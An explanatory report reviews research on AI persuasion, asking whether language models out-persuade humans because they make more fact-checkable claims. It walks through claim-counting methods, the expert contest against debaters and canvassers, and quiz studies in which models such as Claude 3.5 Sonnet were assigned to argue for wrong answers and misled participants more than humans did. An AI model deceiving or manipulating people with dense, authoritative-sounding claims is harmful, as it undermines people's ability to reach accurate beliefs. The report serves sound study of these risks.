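# Do AI persuaders win because they make more factual claims than humans?

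## What is being counted, and why would it matter?

AI persuasion is the attempt by a conversational AI system, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, to change what a person thinks or does. Researchers study it mostly through text chats in which a persuader, either a human or an AI, argues for a position with a persuadee, who arrives with their own opinions. When researchers compare human and AI persuaders on the same task, the AI now tends to be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat even champion debaters and professional canvassers. AI persuaders also make many more factual claims than humans do. Whether they win because they make more claims depends on how researchers measure persuasion and what they count as a claim.

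### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used a typical design on an unusually large scale. They recruited UK adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and gave each participant a political statement, such as that the police should be free to use live facial recognition in public spaces. Participants answered three questions about the policy on scales from 0 to 100: how far they supported it, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers averaged the three answers to measure each participant's attitude. An AI then argued for the statement in a chat of two to ten turns, and participants answered the same questions again. The persuasive chats lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

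Researchers need a control group because people's answers drift a little when they are asked the same question twice. They randomly assign some participants to this group, who chat with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as dogs or the pleasures of working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final attitude between the people who talked with a persuader and the control group, in percentage points (pp). If both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 61 − 52 = 9 pp. The researchers also adjust for each person's starting attitude, which makes the estimate more precise.

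An effect of 9 pp means that people moved an average of nine points on a 100-point scale, not that nine people in a hundred changed sides. The effect is the same whether everyone moves by nine points or a third of the group moves by 27 and the rest don't move.

People who quit halfway can undermine random assignment, because those who leave an irritating chat may differ from those who stay. In the levers study, between 2% and 4% of participants left after random assignment without reporting a final attitude. The main results held when the researchers assumed that these participants' attitudes had not changed.

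A head-to-head contest also randomly assigns each persuadee to either a human or an AI, both of whom argue for the same position. The AI advantage is the AI's persuasive effect minus the human's. Because assignment is random, the two groups of persuadees are alike on average before they start, so a reliable difference afterwards must come from the persuaders.

### What counts as a claim

A fact-checkable claim is a statement about the world that someone could in principle check against evidence. "Burglaries in the city fell by a tenth last year" is a fact-checkable claim, but "You deserve to feel safe", questions and expressions of sympathy are not. The claim doesn't have to be true, so an invented statistic counts the same as an accurate one.

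The levers study produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, too many to read by hand, so the researchers used AI models to count the claims and then check them. To get the count, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, listed the fact-checkable claims in each message. The researchers told it to keep any place, date or source attached to a claim, so that the claim would make sense on its own, and to skip anything obvious or very widely known. To measure accuracy, a version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and scored it from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated scores above 50 as accurate. The expert contest study, the 2026 work with debaters and canvassers, applied a similar two-stage count to every message from a persuader, human or AI.

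An invented example shows what such a count picks up. The policy is free bus travel, the town of Aldbridge does not exist, and a number follows each claim. A human persuader writes:

> I think free buses are fair. Everyone needs to get around, whatever they earn. Aldbridge scrapped its fares in March 2019 (1), and by 2021 passenger numbers were up 38 per cent (2). Why shouldn't we have that here?

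In a separate chat, an AI persuader argues for the same policy:

> Cost is a reasonable worry. Collecting fares is expensive (1), and buses run faster when nobody has to pay the driver (2). Aldbridge dropped its fares in 2019 (3), and passenger numbers rose by more than a third within two years (4). Many of the new passengers had previously driven (5), so you might notice the difference even if you never take a bus. Poorer households also rely on buses more than richer ones do (6). I care most about who can reach a job or a doctor without owning a car, and about what sort of town you would like your children to live in ten years from now. I understand that you would rather see the money go to road repairs, and that's fair. If the council could pay for both, would you support free buses?

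The human's remark about fairness is an opinion, and "everyone needs to get around" is too obvious to count. The human therefore makes two claims and the AI makes six.

| Measure | Human message | AI message |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 words | 150 words |
| Claim volume | 2 claims | 6 claims |
| Claim density | 5 per 100 words | 4 per 100 words |
| Specificity (claims with a number, date or named place) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 |

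Claim volume is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or a whole conversation. Claim density is the number per 100 words. Specificity is how much precise detail a claim gives, such as numbers, dates, places and named sources. It has no agreed unit, and the table uses a crude measure, the share of claims with at least one such detail. The AI message has three times the claim volume of the human one but lower density and specificity. Even where both persuaders cite Aldbridge, the human's "38 per cent" is more specific than the AI's "more than a third" and easier to prove wrong.

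Volume and density are linked by simple arithmetic:

claim volume = claim density × number of words ÷ 100

A persuader can therefore raise the volume by packing more claims into each sentence or by writing more sentences. Throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time, limits the second method. If the human above needs two minutes per message, ten minutes of writing produces five messages and ten claims. An AI that writes its 150 words in a second is limited instead by how fast the persuadee reads and replies.

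The papers use these words differently from this report. The glossary of the levers study defines "information density" as the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation, which is claim volume because it isn't divided by length. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind much of this research, also explains the term as volume. The expert contest study uses "claim density" for the same thing.

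### Can a model count claims?

The model's counts of factual claims match those of professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers' counts match each other. Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of the AI messages from the levers study. The model's counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of the two fact-checkers' counts, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The model's correlation was 0.93 with one fact-checker but only 0.69 with the other, and the two fact-checkers' counts correlated at 0.78 with each other.

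This check has gaps, though. A correlation shows that the model and the humans rank messages similarly by number of claims, but it would be just as high if the model found twice as many claims as the humans in every message. All 198 messages also came from GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show whether the model is equally good at spotting claims in the looser prose of people typing under time pressure. That gap matters more for a comparison of humans with AI.

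Outright extraction mistakes seem rare, at least on easier text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 factual answers. Two of its authors judged 409 of the claims faithful to the original answers and found that the model had missed only three.

It is harder to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. "Aldbridge scrapped its fares in March 2019" is one claim in the example above, but a stricter counter could split it into the scrapping and the date, which would give the human three claims. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on scoring such splits, notes that cutting the same text into a different number of pieces changes the resulting accuracy score. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the field has no standard way to judge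 whether an extraction is good. So a figure such as "12 claims" means little by itself, and figures from two studies with different instructions may not be comparable. A ratio within one study is safer because the same model applies the same rule to both sides, though it could still mislead if polished writing splits more easily than casual writing.

The levers researchers also worried about writing style, so they repeated the analysis with a measure that doesn't depend on a claim-counting model. After the chat, persuadees had rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Using this rating in place of the claim count gave essentially the same pattern of results. The rating has its own weaknesses, since a persuadee who has just changed their mind may feel that they learned something whatever the message contained.

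### Where the idea came from

The levers study covers 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, who talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The models made 466,769 fact-checkable claims. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, which they drew at random from eight prompts. One prompt told the model to tell stories, another to appeal to the person's moral values, and another to listen first and argue later. The "information" prompt told it to lead with facts and evidence, and a bare prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

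The information prompt had the largest effect, 10.6 pp against 8.3 pp for the bare prompt, and it also produced the most claims. There were good reasons to expect otherwise, since on one influential view people reject political evidence that threatens their group, so a persuader does better to appeal to identity and feeling. The moral and listening prompts did worse than the bare one, though the researchers add that these gentler strategies may suffer when an AI uses them, for instance if people doubt its empathy.

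Across all eight prompts, those that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim went with another 0.30 pp of persuasive effect (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38), or three points on the attitude scale for every ten claims. The correlation was 0.77, but that estimate is much less precise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions, including the different models and training methods, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

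This is strong evidence that the number of factual claims is linked to persuasion, and weaker evidence that it causes persuasion. The prompts were assigned to models at random, so they did cause the differences in persuasion. But a prompt that asks for facts may also lead the model to pick better arguments or sound more authoritative. Those changes might persuade people, while the number of claims only rises alongside them.

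Every persuader in the levers study was an AI, which is a more basic limit on what it can show about the contest between humans and AI. The researchers could compare AI that made many claims with AI that made few, but they could not say why AI beats humans, or even whether it does. They predicted that if claims drive persuasion, AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce large quantities of information almost instantly during a conversation. The expert contest study later took up this idea by comparing AI with human persuaders.

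The question therefore has two parts. Do AI persuaders make more claims than humans who argue for the same position? If so, does that gap cause the AI advantage? Even if an AI makes more claims and moves attitudes further in a head-to-head contest, the claims may not be the reason, because the AI also differs from the human in other ways, such as length, speed and tone. The causal explanation is one of mediation, in which the type of persuader changes the number of claims, and the number of claims changes attitudes. If that is right, and if the levers study's 0.30 pp per claim carries over to humans, then an AI that makes 20 more claims than its human rival should gain about 6 pp from them, and should lose most of its lead when limited to as few claims as the human makes. If the claims are only a by-product of something else that AI does well, removing the extra claims should make little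 difference.

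## How large is the AI advantage over human persuaders?

In the expert contest study, AI moved political attitudes by about 13 percentage points, while four groups of human persuaders moved them by between 5 and 8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations to charity, where AI also outperformed humans. In other contests, with different tasks and older models, AI had a smaller lead or none.

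### AI against debaters and canvassers

The attitude experiments measured persuasive effects in the same way as the levers study, on ten UK policy stances. A web platform randomly paired each persuadee with an AI or with a human persuader who was logged in. The two took turns sending text messages. The persuadee could leave after the second turn, and conversations were limited to ten turns. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

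The researchers did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They also disabled copying and pasting, so that no human could pass off AI-written text as their own.

The AI persuaders were six models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. All six received the "information" prompt, which had worked best in the levers study, so an AI with a different prompt might do worse.

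The human side had four groups:

- **Random laypeople** were 132 ordinary Prolific workers.
- **Selected laypeople** were 87 of the best performers from a four-round knockout tournament, which 1,154 Prolific workers had entered.
- **Elite debaters** were 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition. Four were world champions.
- **Professional canvassers** were 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations each over their careers.

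Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's persuasive effect and AI's lead over it.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

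AI moved people nearly three times as far as a random layperson did, and about one and a half times as far as an elite debater. Skill helps humans, since the selected laypeople moved people one and a half times as far as the random ones, but expertise beyond that added little. The debaters, who had nine years of competitive experience on average, beat the selected laypeople by only about 1 percentage point, and the canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople. Coaching the debaters afterwards narrowed their gap with AI but didn't close it.

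The AI beat the debaters by a clear margin, but the size of that lead is the least settled number in the table. The table's figure of 4.6 pp uses a single AI estimate that pools all three attitude experiments. The lead was 6.0 pp when the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI tested alongside them in the first experiment. That comparison is closer to random assignment, because the pooled estimate includes models and conversations from later experiments.

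AI persuaders outperformed humans on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp. They also had a statistically significant lead in 45 of 49 overlapping subgroups of persuadees, defined by age, politics, personality and other traits.

AI's lead was 8.7 pp among persuadees who started out fairly hostile to the stance (at the 25th percentile of starting attitudes) and 3.7 pp among those who started out fairly friendly to it (at the 75th percentile). Part of that difference may exist because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp).

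AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who opposed the stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI. Around 5% of matched persuadees gave no final attitude. AI kept its lead when the researchers recalculated it under the most unfavourable assumptions about who had left.

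### Did any individual human beat the AI?

A group average could hide a few brilliant persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 laypeople and debaters. Forty-three debaters returned after coaching and were estimated a second time, for a total of 318 estimates. None of the estimates exceeded the AI average of 13.9 pp in those two experiments. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater.

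These estimates are uncertain because most of the humans held few conversations, from about eight each for the random laypeople to about 25 for the coached debaters. An average persuader who happens to meet several open-minded people can therefore appear exceptional. The researchers' statistical model corrects for this by pulling each person's estimate towards their group's average, more strongly when there is less data. This makes the estimates more accurate overall but true outliers harder to detect.

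They therefore ran the analysis again without the correction. This time, three of the 318 estimates were above AI by more than the usual statistical threshold. The researchers point out that about 16 would cross it by luck if every human were exactly as good as AI. Most humans are clearly worse than that, so luck should produce fewer than 16, and the test can't rule out that one or two of the three really were AI's equal. It does show that such people are rare, even among champions, and that nobody in the sample reliably beat AI.

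The sample also leaves out some skilled persuaders, such as salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who Hackenburg and colleagues say might do better. Every persuader was also a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade, whereas a friend or a family doctor may have an influence that neither AI nor a debater can match.

A lead in an experiment also does not guarantee a lead elsewhere. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and few people outside a study will give a persuader 14 minutes of attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also accepts the experimental results but sees no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. Most of the effect had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues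 contacted persuadees again months later. These are good reasons not to predict election results from the table above, but they do not explain why AI wins when both sides have the same kind of conversation.

### Questions with a right answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Quiz questions have correct answers, so the experiment could show whether people ended up closer to the truth, which experiments on policy attitudes can't. Of the 1,242 participants, 354 were persuaders and 888 were quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers. The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers, covering trivia, common illusions and forecasts of future events.

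Some quiz takers answered alone, while others chatted during each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They were told that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer (truthful persuasion) or the incorrect one (deceptive persuasion). Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

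The main measure was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Humans | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Truthful persuasion | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Deceptive persuasion | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |

Compliance differs from persuasive effect because a quiz taker who already knows the answer counts as complying with a truthful persuader, even if the persuader had no influence. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, so a persuader with no influence would have a compliance rate of about 70% when truthful and 30% when deceptive.

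Comparing participants with people who took the quiz alone gives a better measure of influence. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it came from Claude and by 7.8 points when it came from humans. Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it came from Claude and by 7.8 points when it came from humans. Claude therefore had between one and a half times and twice the influence of the human persuaders, a bigger advantage than it had in compliance rates.

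Claude's lead over humans was larger when it was deceiving people. Liu and colleagues point out that truthful persuaders had less room to make a difference because 70% of answers were already right, so the larger lead doesn't necessarily mean AI is especially good at deception.

The lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each later question, while the humans' influence stayed steady. This was probably because quiz takers noticed Claude arguing for wrong answers. Among people who had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% on later questions. People who had the same experience with a human persuader showed no such drop. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that the AI advantage depends partly on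 initial trust, which AI can lose.

DeepSeek v3, tested in a follow-up experiment, did less well than Claude. Overall compliance was 62.6%, against 59.3% for humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek had a significant lead only in deceptive persuasion, 34.7% against 28.2%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Claude because the follow-up had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues instead compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using the two types of question that both experiments shared, so there was no random assignment between DeepSeek and the humans. Still, the result suggests that AI models differ in how persuasive they are.

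The gap was wider with a newer model, GPT-5, in the last of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered reasoning questions, many of them about physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with either GPT-5 or another participant, whom the researchers described only as "an advisor". The researchers had told the advisor which answer to argue for. After each discussion, participants answered the question again and learned whether they were right.

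Participants' final answers matched their advisor's 83% of the time when the advisor was GPT-5 and 65% when it was human. As with compliance in the quiz study, both figures include conversations in which the participant agreed with the advisor from the start. The gap is wider among people who began by disagreeing. On the first question, before participants could know how reliable their advisor was, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of them and human advisors persuaded 50%.

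On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. If GPT-5 had been right on all four earlier questions, it persuaded 90% of participants, compared with 51% for a human with the same record. If it had been right on only two, it persuaded 55%, compared with 45% for a human. GPT-5's lead was therefore only 10 percentage points, rather than 39, when participants had seen it make mistakes, much as Claude kept only a small part of its lead in the quiz.

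This contest was less even than the one with debaters. The human advisors were ordinary participants with no training or research time, and on 48% of the questions they had to argue against their own answer. An advisor who understands a physics puzzle can explain why an answer is right, but Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans often couldn't, even when arguing for the correct answer. The 18-point gap therefore probably reflects a difference in expertise as well as persuasive skill.

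GPT-5 was more persuasive than the humans even though 94% of the people who talked with it recognised it as an AI when Jones and colleagues asked them at the end. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans', which may have helped people recognise it.

### Why did earlier studies find a tie?

A few years ago, AI and human persuaders looked much more evenly matched. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Each debate lasted ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education,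 job status and politics.

Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human. People's odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view were 21.9% higher against GPT-4 than against a human, but the 95% interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. With the personal details, the odds were 81.2% higher, and the interval was entirely above zero (26.0% to 160.7%). Leaving aside ties, this means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of comparisons (1.812 ÷ 2.812). The same details did not detectably help human persuaders.

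GPT-4 with personal details beat humans, but the experiment was too small to show that the details were the reason. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them, but that claim rested on a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and withdrew the conclusion.

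The debate format probably made GPT-4 less persuasive. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human rivals wrote more than it did. The people it was trying to persuade also had to argue for the opposite side. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to finish more attached to the side they had been given, which made it hard for any persuader to show an effect.

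A broader review of the early work also found that AI systems and humans were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz study. The average difference between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

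The results behind that average varied a lot, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. AI was more persuasive in some studies and humans were in others, a mixture that would produce an average near zero.

The comparisons also used old models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested single written messages rather than conversations, and two of those asked people how effective a message seemed instead of measuring whether it changed their minds.

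Tadepalli attributes most of the variation in results to the choice of model, format and topic, which would explain why frontier models in live conversation now pull ahead. That may well be right, but the meta-analysis supports it only weakly. Hölbling and colleagues found that none of the three factors made a significant difference when tested alone. When they tested all three together, AI did 0.49 standard deviations worse against humans in single messages than in conversations, which is a large gap. But the same analysis also found, implausibly, that GPT-3 models beat GPT-4 models. It estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise.

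The designs of the experiments are a better guide. Most of the single messages in the meta-analysis were shorter than 200 words, whether written by a human or an AI. The writer of a short, fixed message can't respond to a particular reader's concerns, and gains nothing from being able to produce a lot of relevant material in seconds. Both abilities help in live conversation. If AI's strength is producing material quickly, the same model should do much better in a chat than in a leaflet.

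Better models have probably helped as well. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the expert contest study's attitude experiments, and the quiz study got different results from two models on a similar task. But none of these contests varied the model and the format separately against the same human persuaders, so we can't tell how much of the change each explains. Live conversation isn't enough by itself to give AI a clear lead. In the GPT-4 debates, where the AI had to write less than the humans, it had no clear lead without personal details.

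## How many more claims do AI persuaders make?

In the expert contest study, AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims in an average conversation. Elite debaters made about three, or between four and five after coaching, so AI made roughly twelve times as many claims before coaching and eight times as many after. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from length, since AI wrote far more text with a similar density of claims.

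### The count for each group

Hackenburg and colleagues directly report the AI average and a figure of about 12 claims for Constrained AI, the version that had to match human message length and reply time. For the debaters, they report only the change in the main text of the paper. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Dividing 1.6 by 0.54 gives about 3.0 claims before coaching, and therefore about 4.6 after.

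Both published figures are rounded, so the starting level could be anywhere from 2.8 to 3.1. It also describes only 40 of the 56 debaters in the first experiment, the ones who returned for the second and had fact-checked conversations in both.

The main text gives no average claim counts for laypeople or canvassers, but a chart that includes the laypeople shows that the human groups that persuaded more also made more claims. The random laypeople persuaded least, so they probably made fewer than three claims per conversation. The canvassers probably also made fewer claims than the debaters, since adding them to the analysis left the pattern unchanged.

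### More words, or more claims per word?

AI may have made more claims than humans because it made more claims per 100 words, because it wrote more, or both. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report claims per 100 words, but other averages in their paper allow a rough calculation.

AI wrote 294 words per message, its conversations lasted 6.5 turns, and a persuader sends one message per turn:

294 × 6.5 ≈ 1,911 words per conversation

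37 ÷ 1,911 × 100 ≈ 1.9 claims per 100 words

For the debaters, coaching added 9.8 words per message, a rise of 19%, which implies about 61 words per message afterwards. Their conversations lasted 4.7 turns:

61 × 4.7 ≈ 287 words per conversation

4.6 ÷ 287 × 100 ≈ 1.6 claims per 100 words

The same method gives a density for Constrained AI. The table's last column and the debaters' word and claim figures are calculated from the published averages; Hackenburg and colleagues did not publish these figures.

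| Persuader | Words per message | Turns | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | 6.5 | 37 | 1.9 |
| Constrained AI | 51 | 6.4 | 12 | 3.7 |
| Coached elite debaters | 61 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

A single AI message was about as long as everything a coached debater wrote in a whole conversation. At the debaters' density of claims, AI would still have made about 31 claims in its 1,911 words. The debaters would have made between five and six claims in their 287 words if they had matched AI's density, only one more than they did. AI wrote more mostly because its messages were almost five times as long, and partly because its conversations ran for more turns.

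These densities are rough because the figure of 294 words comes from the first experiment and the turn counts from the second. Multiplying two averages also gives the wrong total if, say, persuadees who received very long messages tended to leave early. An error of a fifth in AI's word count could erase the difference between 1.9 and 1.6, so it is safest to treat AI and the coached debaters as having about the same density. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by much more than their words, so their density before coaching was probably lower, at about 1.2. That estimate assumes that their earlier conversations had the same number of turns.

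Constrained AI's claim density is about twice that of ordinary AI. When the researchers cut AI's messages to about a sixth of their usual length, the number of claims fell only to about a third. AI can evidently fit more claims into a given length than it does in ordinary use, where it doesn't need to.

Constrained AI also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters while writing only slightly more text. Extra length therefore explains most of the gap between ordinary AI and the debaters, but not the gap that remained when AI had to be as brief as the debaters.

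### Message length in other contests

The quiz study shows a similar difference in length. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 69.9 words, DeepSeek v3 wrote 51.1 and human persuaders wrote 14.2. All three took between two and three turns, so the extra words came from longer messages. Claude wrote more than twice as many sentences as the humans, and its sentences were twice as long.

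Liu and colleagues counted words, though, not claims. A human's 14 words might contain a claim, as in "It's B, the Nile is longer", or none, as in "It's definitely B, trust me". They suggest that an "information-dense" style may have helped the AI models, but their evidence for that style consists of measures of length and reading difficulty. A long message full of difficult words can score highly on all of these measures without stating a checkable fact.

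UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a much smaller experiment, in which 33 participants pretended to be considering a lifestyle change, such as going vegan or buying an electric car. GPT-4 was wordier and made more arguments than the human persuaders, who were better at asking questions to learn about the participant.

AI wrote more than humans in the reasoning contest run by Jones and colleagues, as it did against the debaters. The GPT-4 debates are an exception, but the researchers had kept GPT-4's messages short. The difference in length is therefore well established, but the evidence that AI makes more claims is much narrower, because only the expert contest study counted claims on both sides.

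### How much do AI counts vary?

The levers study's totals give an average of about five claims per AI conversation, far fewer than 37 and only slightly more than a coached debater makes. That average includes conversations with small, weak models and with prompts that didn't ask for facts.

The same model can make many more claims when given a different prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Training for persuasion had a smaller effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the persuadee's mind most, and the AI sent that reply. This added about one claim per conversation for the open models in one experiment and about a third of a claim for the commercial models in another.

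Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) made a more recent count in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a study of whether people resist a chatbot more when they know its purpose. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults discussed 60 of the levers study's policies with GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model. The chatbot used the information prompt, and the researchers counted its claims with the levers study's method.

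Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message, compared with 0.70 in the levers study. They consider the newer model the most obvious explanation for the difference, but they warn that this was not a controlled comparison between models.

The prompt is probably at least as important. The 0.70 figure averages all the levers study's conditions, most of which did not use the information prompt, while every conversation in the newer study did. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims in at most ten turns, or at least 2.5 per turn. The older model made more claims per message than the newer one when both had the same instructions, so the jump from 0.70 to 2.01 is poor evidence that newer models make more claims.

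The AI in the expert contest study made about 5.7 claims per message (37 ÷ 6.5), far more than GPT-5.6-terra did with the same kind of prompt. GPT-5.6-terra averaged only about 8.5 claims per conversation, partly because its conversations could last only six turns. That is less than twice the coached debaters' 4.6. The eightfold and twelvefold gaps came from particular models with a particular prompt in fairly long conversations, so they are not a general ratio between AI and humans.

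### Could the gap be a counting error?

The count could exaggerate AI's lead if AI repeats itself. A model extracts the claims from one message at a time, so a statistic that appears in two messages probably counts twice. AI writes more text, so it has more chances to repeat a point.

An older experiment suggests that repetition can be a serious problem. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human and AI debaters quoted passages from a story to convince a judge. The material quoted by AI debaters was 35% redundant, compared with 3% for human debaters. When a single persuader argued without an opponent, the figures were 26% for AI and 2% for humans.

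The quiz study, which used newer models, found a smaller difference. On average, 44.5% of the words in Claude's messages had appeared in its earlier messages to the same person, compared with 43.4% for humans and 49.7% for DeepSeek. This is only a rough measure of repeated claims, because each question had a new topic and much of the overlap must come from common words such as "the". Even if 35% of AI's claims in the expert contest study were repeats, about 24 would remain, five times the coached debaters' total.

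The count also gives a passing remark the same weight as a decisive statistic. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, sorted the AI's claims into six types. With its standard instructions, the AI made 26.2 claims per conversation. Of these, 47.6% were specific statements about evidence in the world, 23.1% were classed as "minimal", and 15.4% were general or underspecified.

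If the same proportions held in the expert contest study, about 18 of AI's 37 claims would be specific and empirical. That is still about four times the coached debaters' total, even if all of their claims were specific. Removing another 35% for repetition leaves about 11, or two and a half times the debaters' total. These proportions come from other tasks and other models, so this calculation only tests whether the gap would remain if the counts were off by that much.

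Counting every claim equally can also hide differences in the kinds of claims made. In *Just the Facts*, a "No Facts" version of the AI made 7.1 claims per conversation, a little over a quarter of the usual number. But its specific empirical claims fell by a larger proportion, from 12.5 to 0.7. An equal count could therefore understate AI's lead over humans if a larger share of the humans' claims are trivial.

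The fact-checkers tested the claim counter only on AI-written text, which is still the most serious gap in the evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rely on the same test, which is reasonable for a study of a chatbot, but debaters write differently from chatbots.

People in a live chat use shorthand and refer back to what the other person just wrote. A debater might type "they tried that in Wales and it flopped", which makes two claims that the other person would understand. A model that looks for complete, checkable statements might skip both as too vague. AI usually spells out what it is referring to, so its claims are easier to extract. Missing the shorthand claims would make the humans' count too low.

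Missed claims could not plausibly account for the whole gap in volume. A coached debater would have to make a claim every eight words to fit 37 into 287 words. The comparison of densities is much less secure, because if the counter missed just one claim per conversation, the debaters' true density would be about the same as AI's. The comparison with Constrained AI is more secure than the density comparison but less secure than the volume one. The counter would have to miss more than half of the debaters' claims for the two to be actually tied. A hand count of a few hundred debaters' messages, like the one for GPT-4o, would show whether it misses that many.

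## Are the AI's claims more specific, and are they accurate?

AI-written arguments use more statistics and expert opinion than human-written ones, but no study seems to have measured whether AI's claims are more specific than humans' in a live contest. AI's claims are not consistently more or less accurate than humans'. In the expert contest study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, and the people being persuaded could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

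### Statistics and stories in written arguments

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 45 had to write without AI, while the other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated little or none of their text with it, and 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then labelled the types of argument in every essay.

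Heavy users' essays contained more statistical arguments (t = 4.82, p < 0.0001) and more expert opinion (t = −2.78, p < 0.01) than essays written without AI. A t-value compares a difference with the noise in the data, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as significant. The paper describes both differences as increases, so the researchers may have subtracted the groups in opposite orders, which would explain the minus sign. People who wrote their essays themselves argued more from personal experience.

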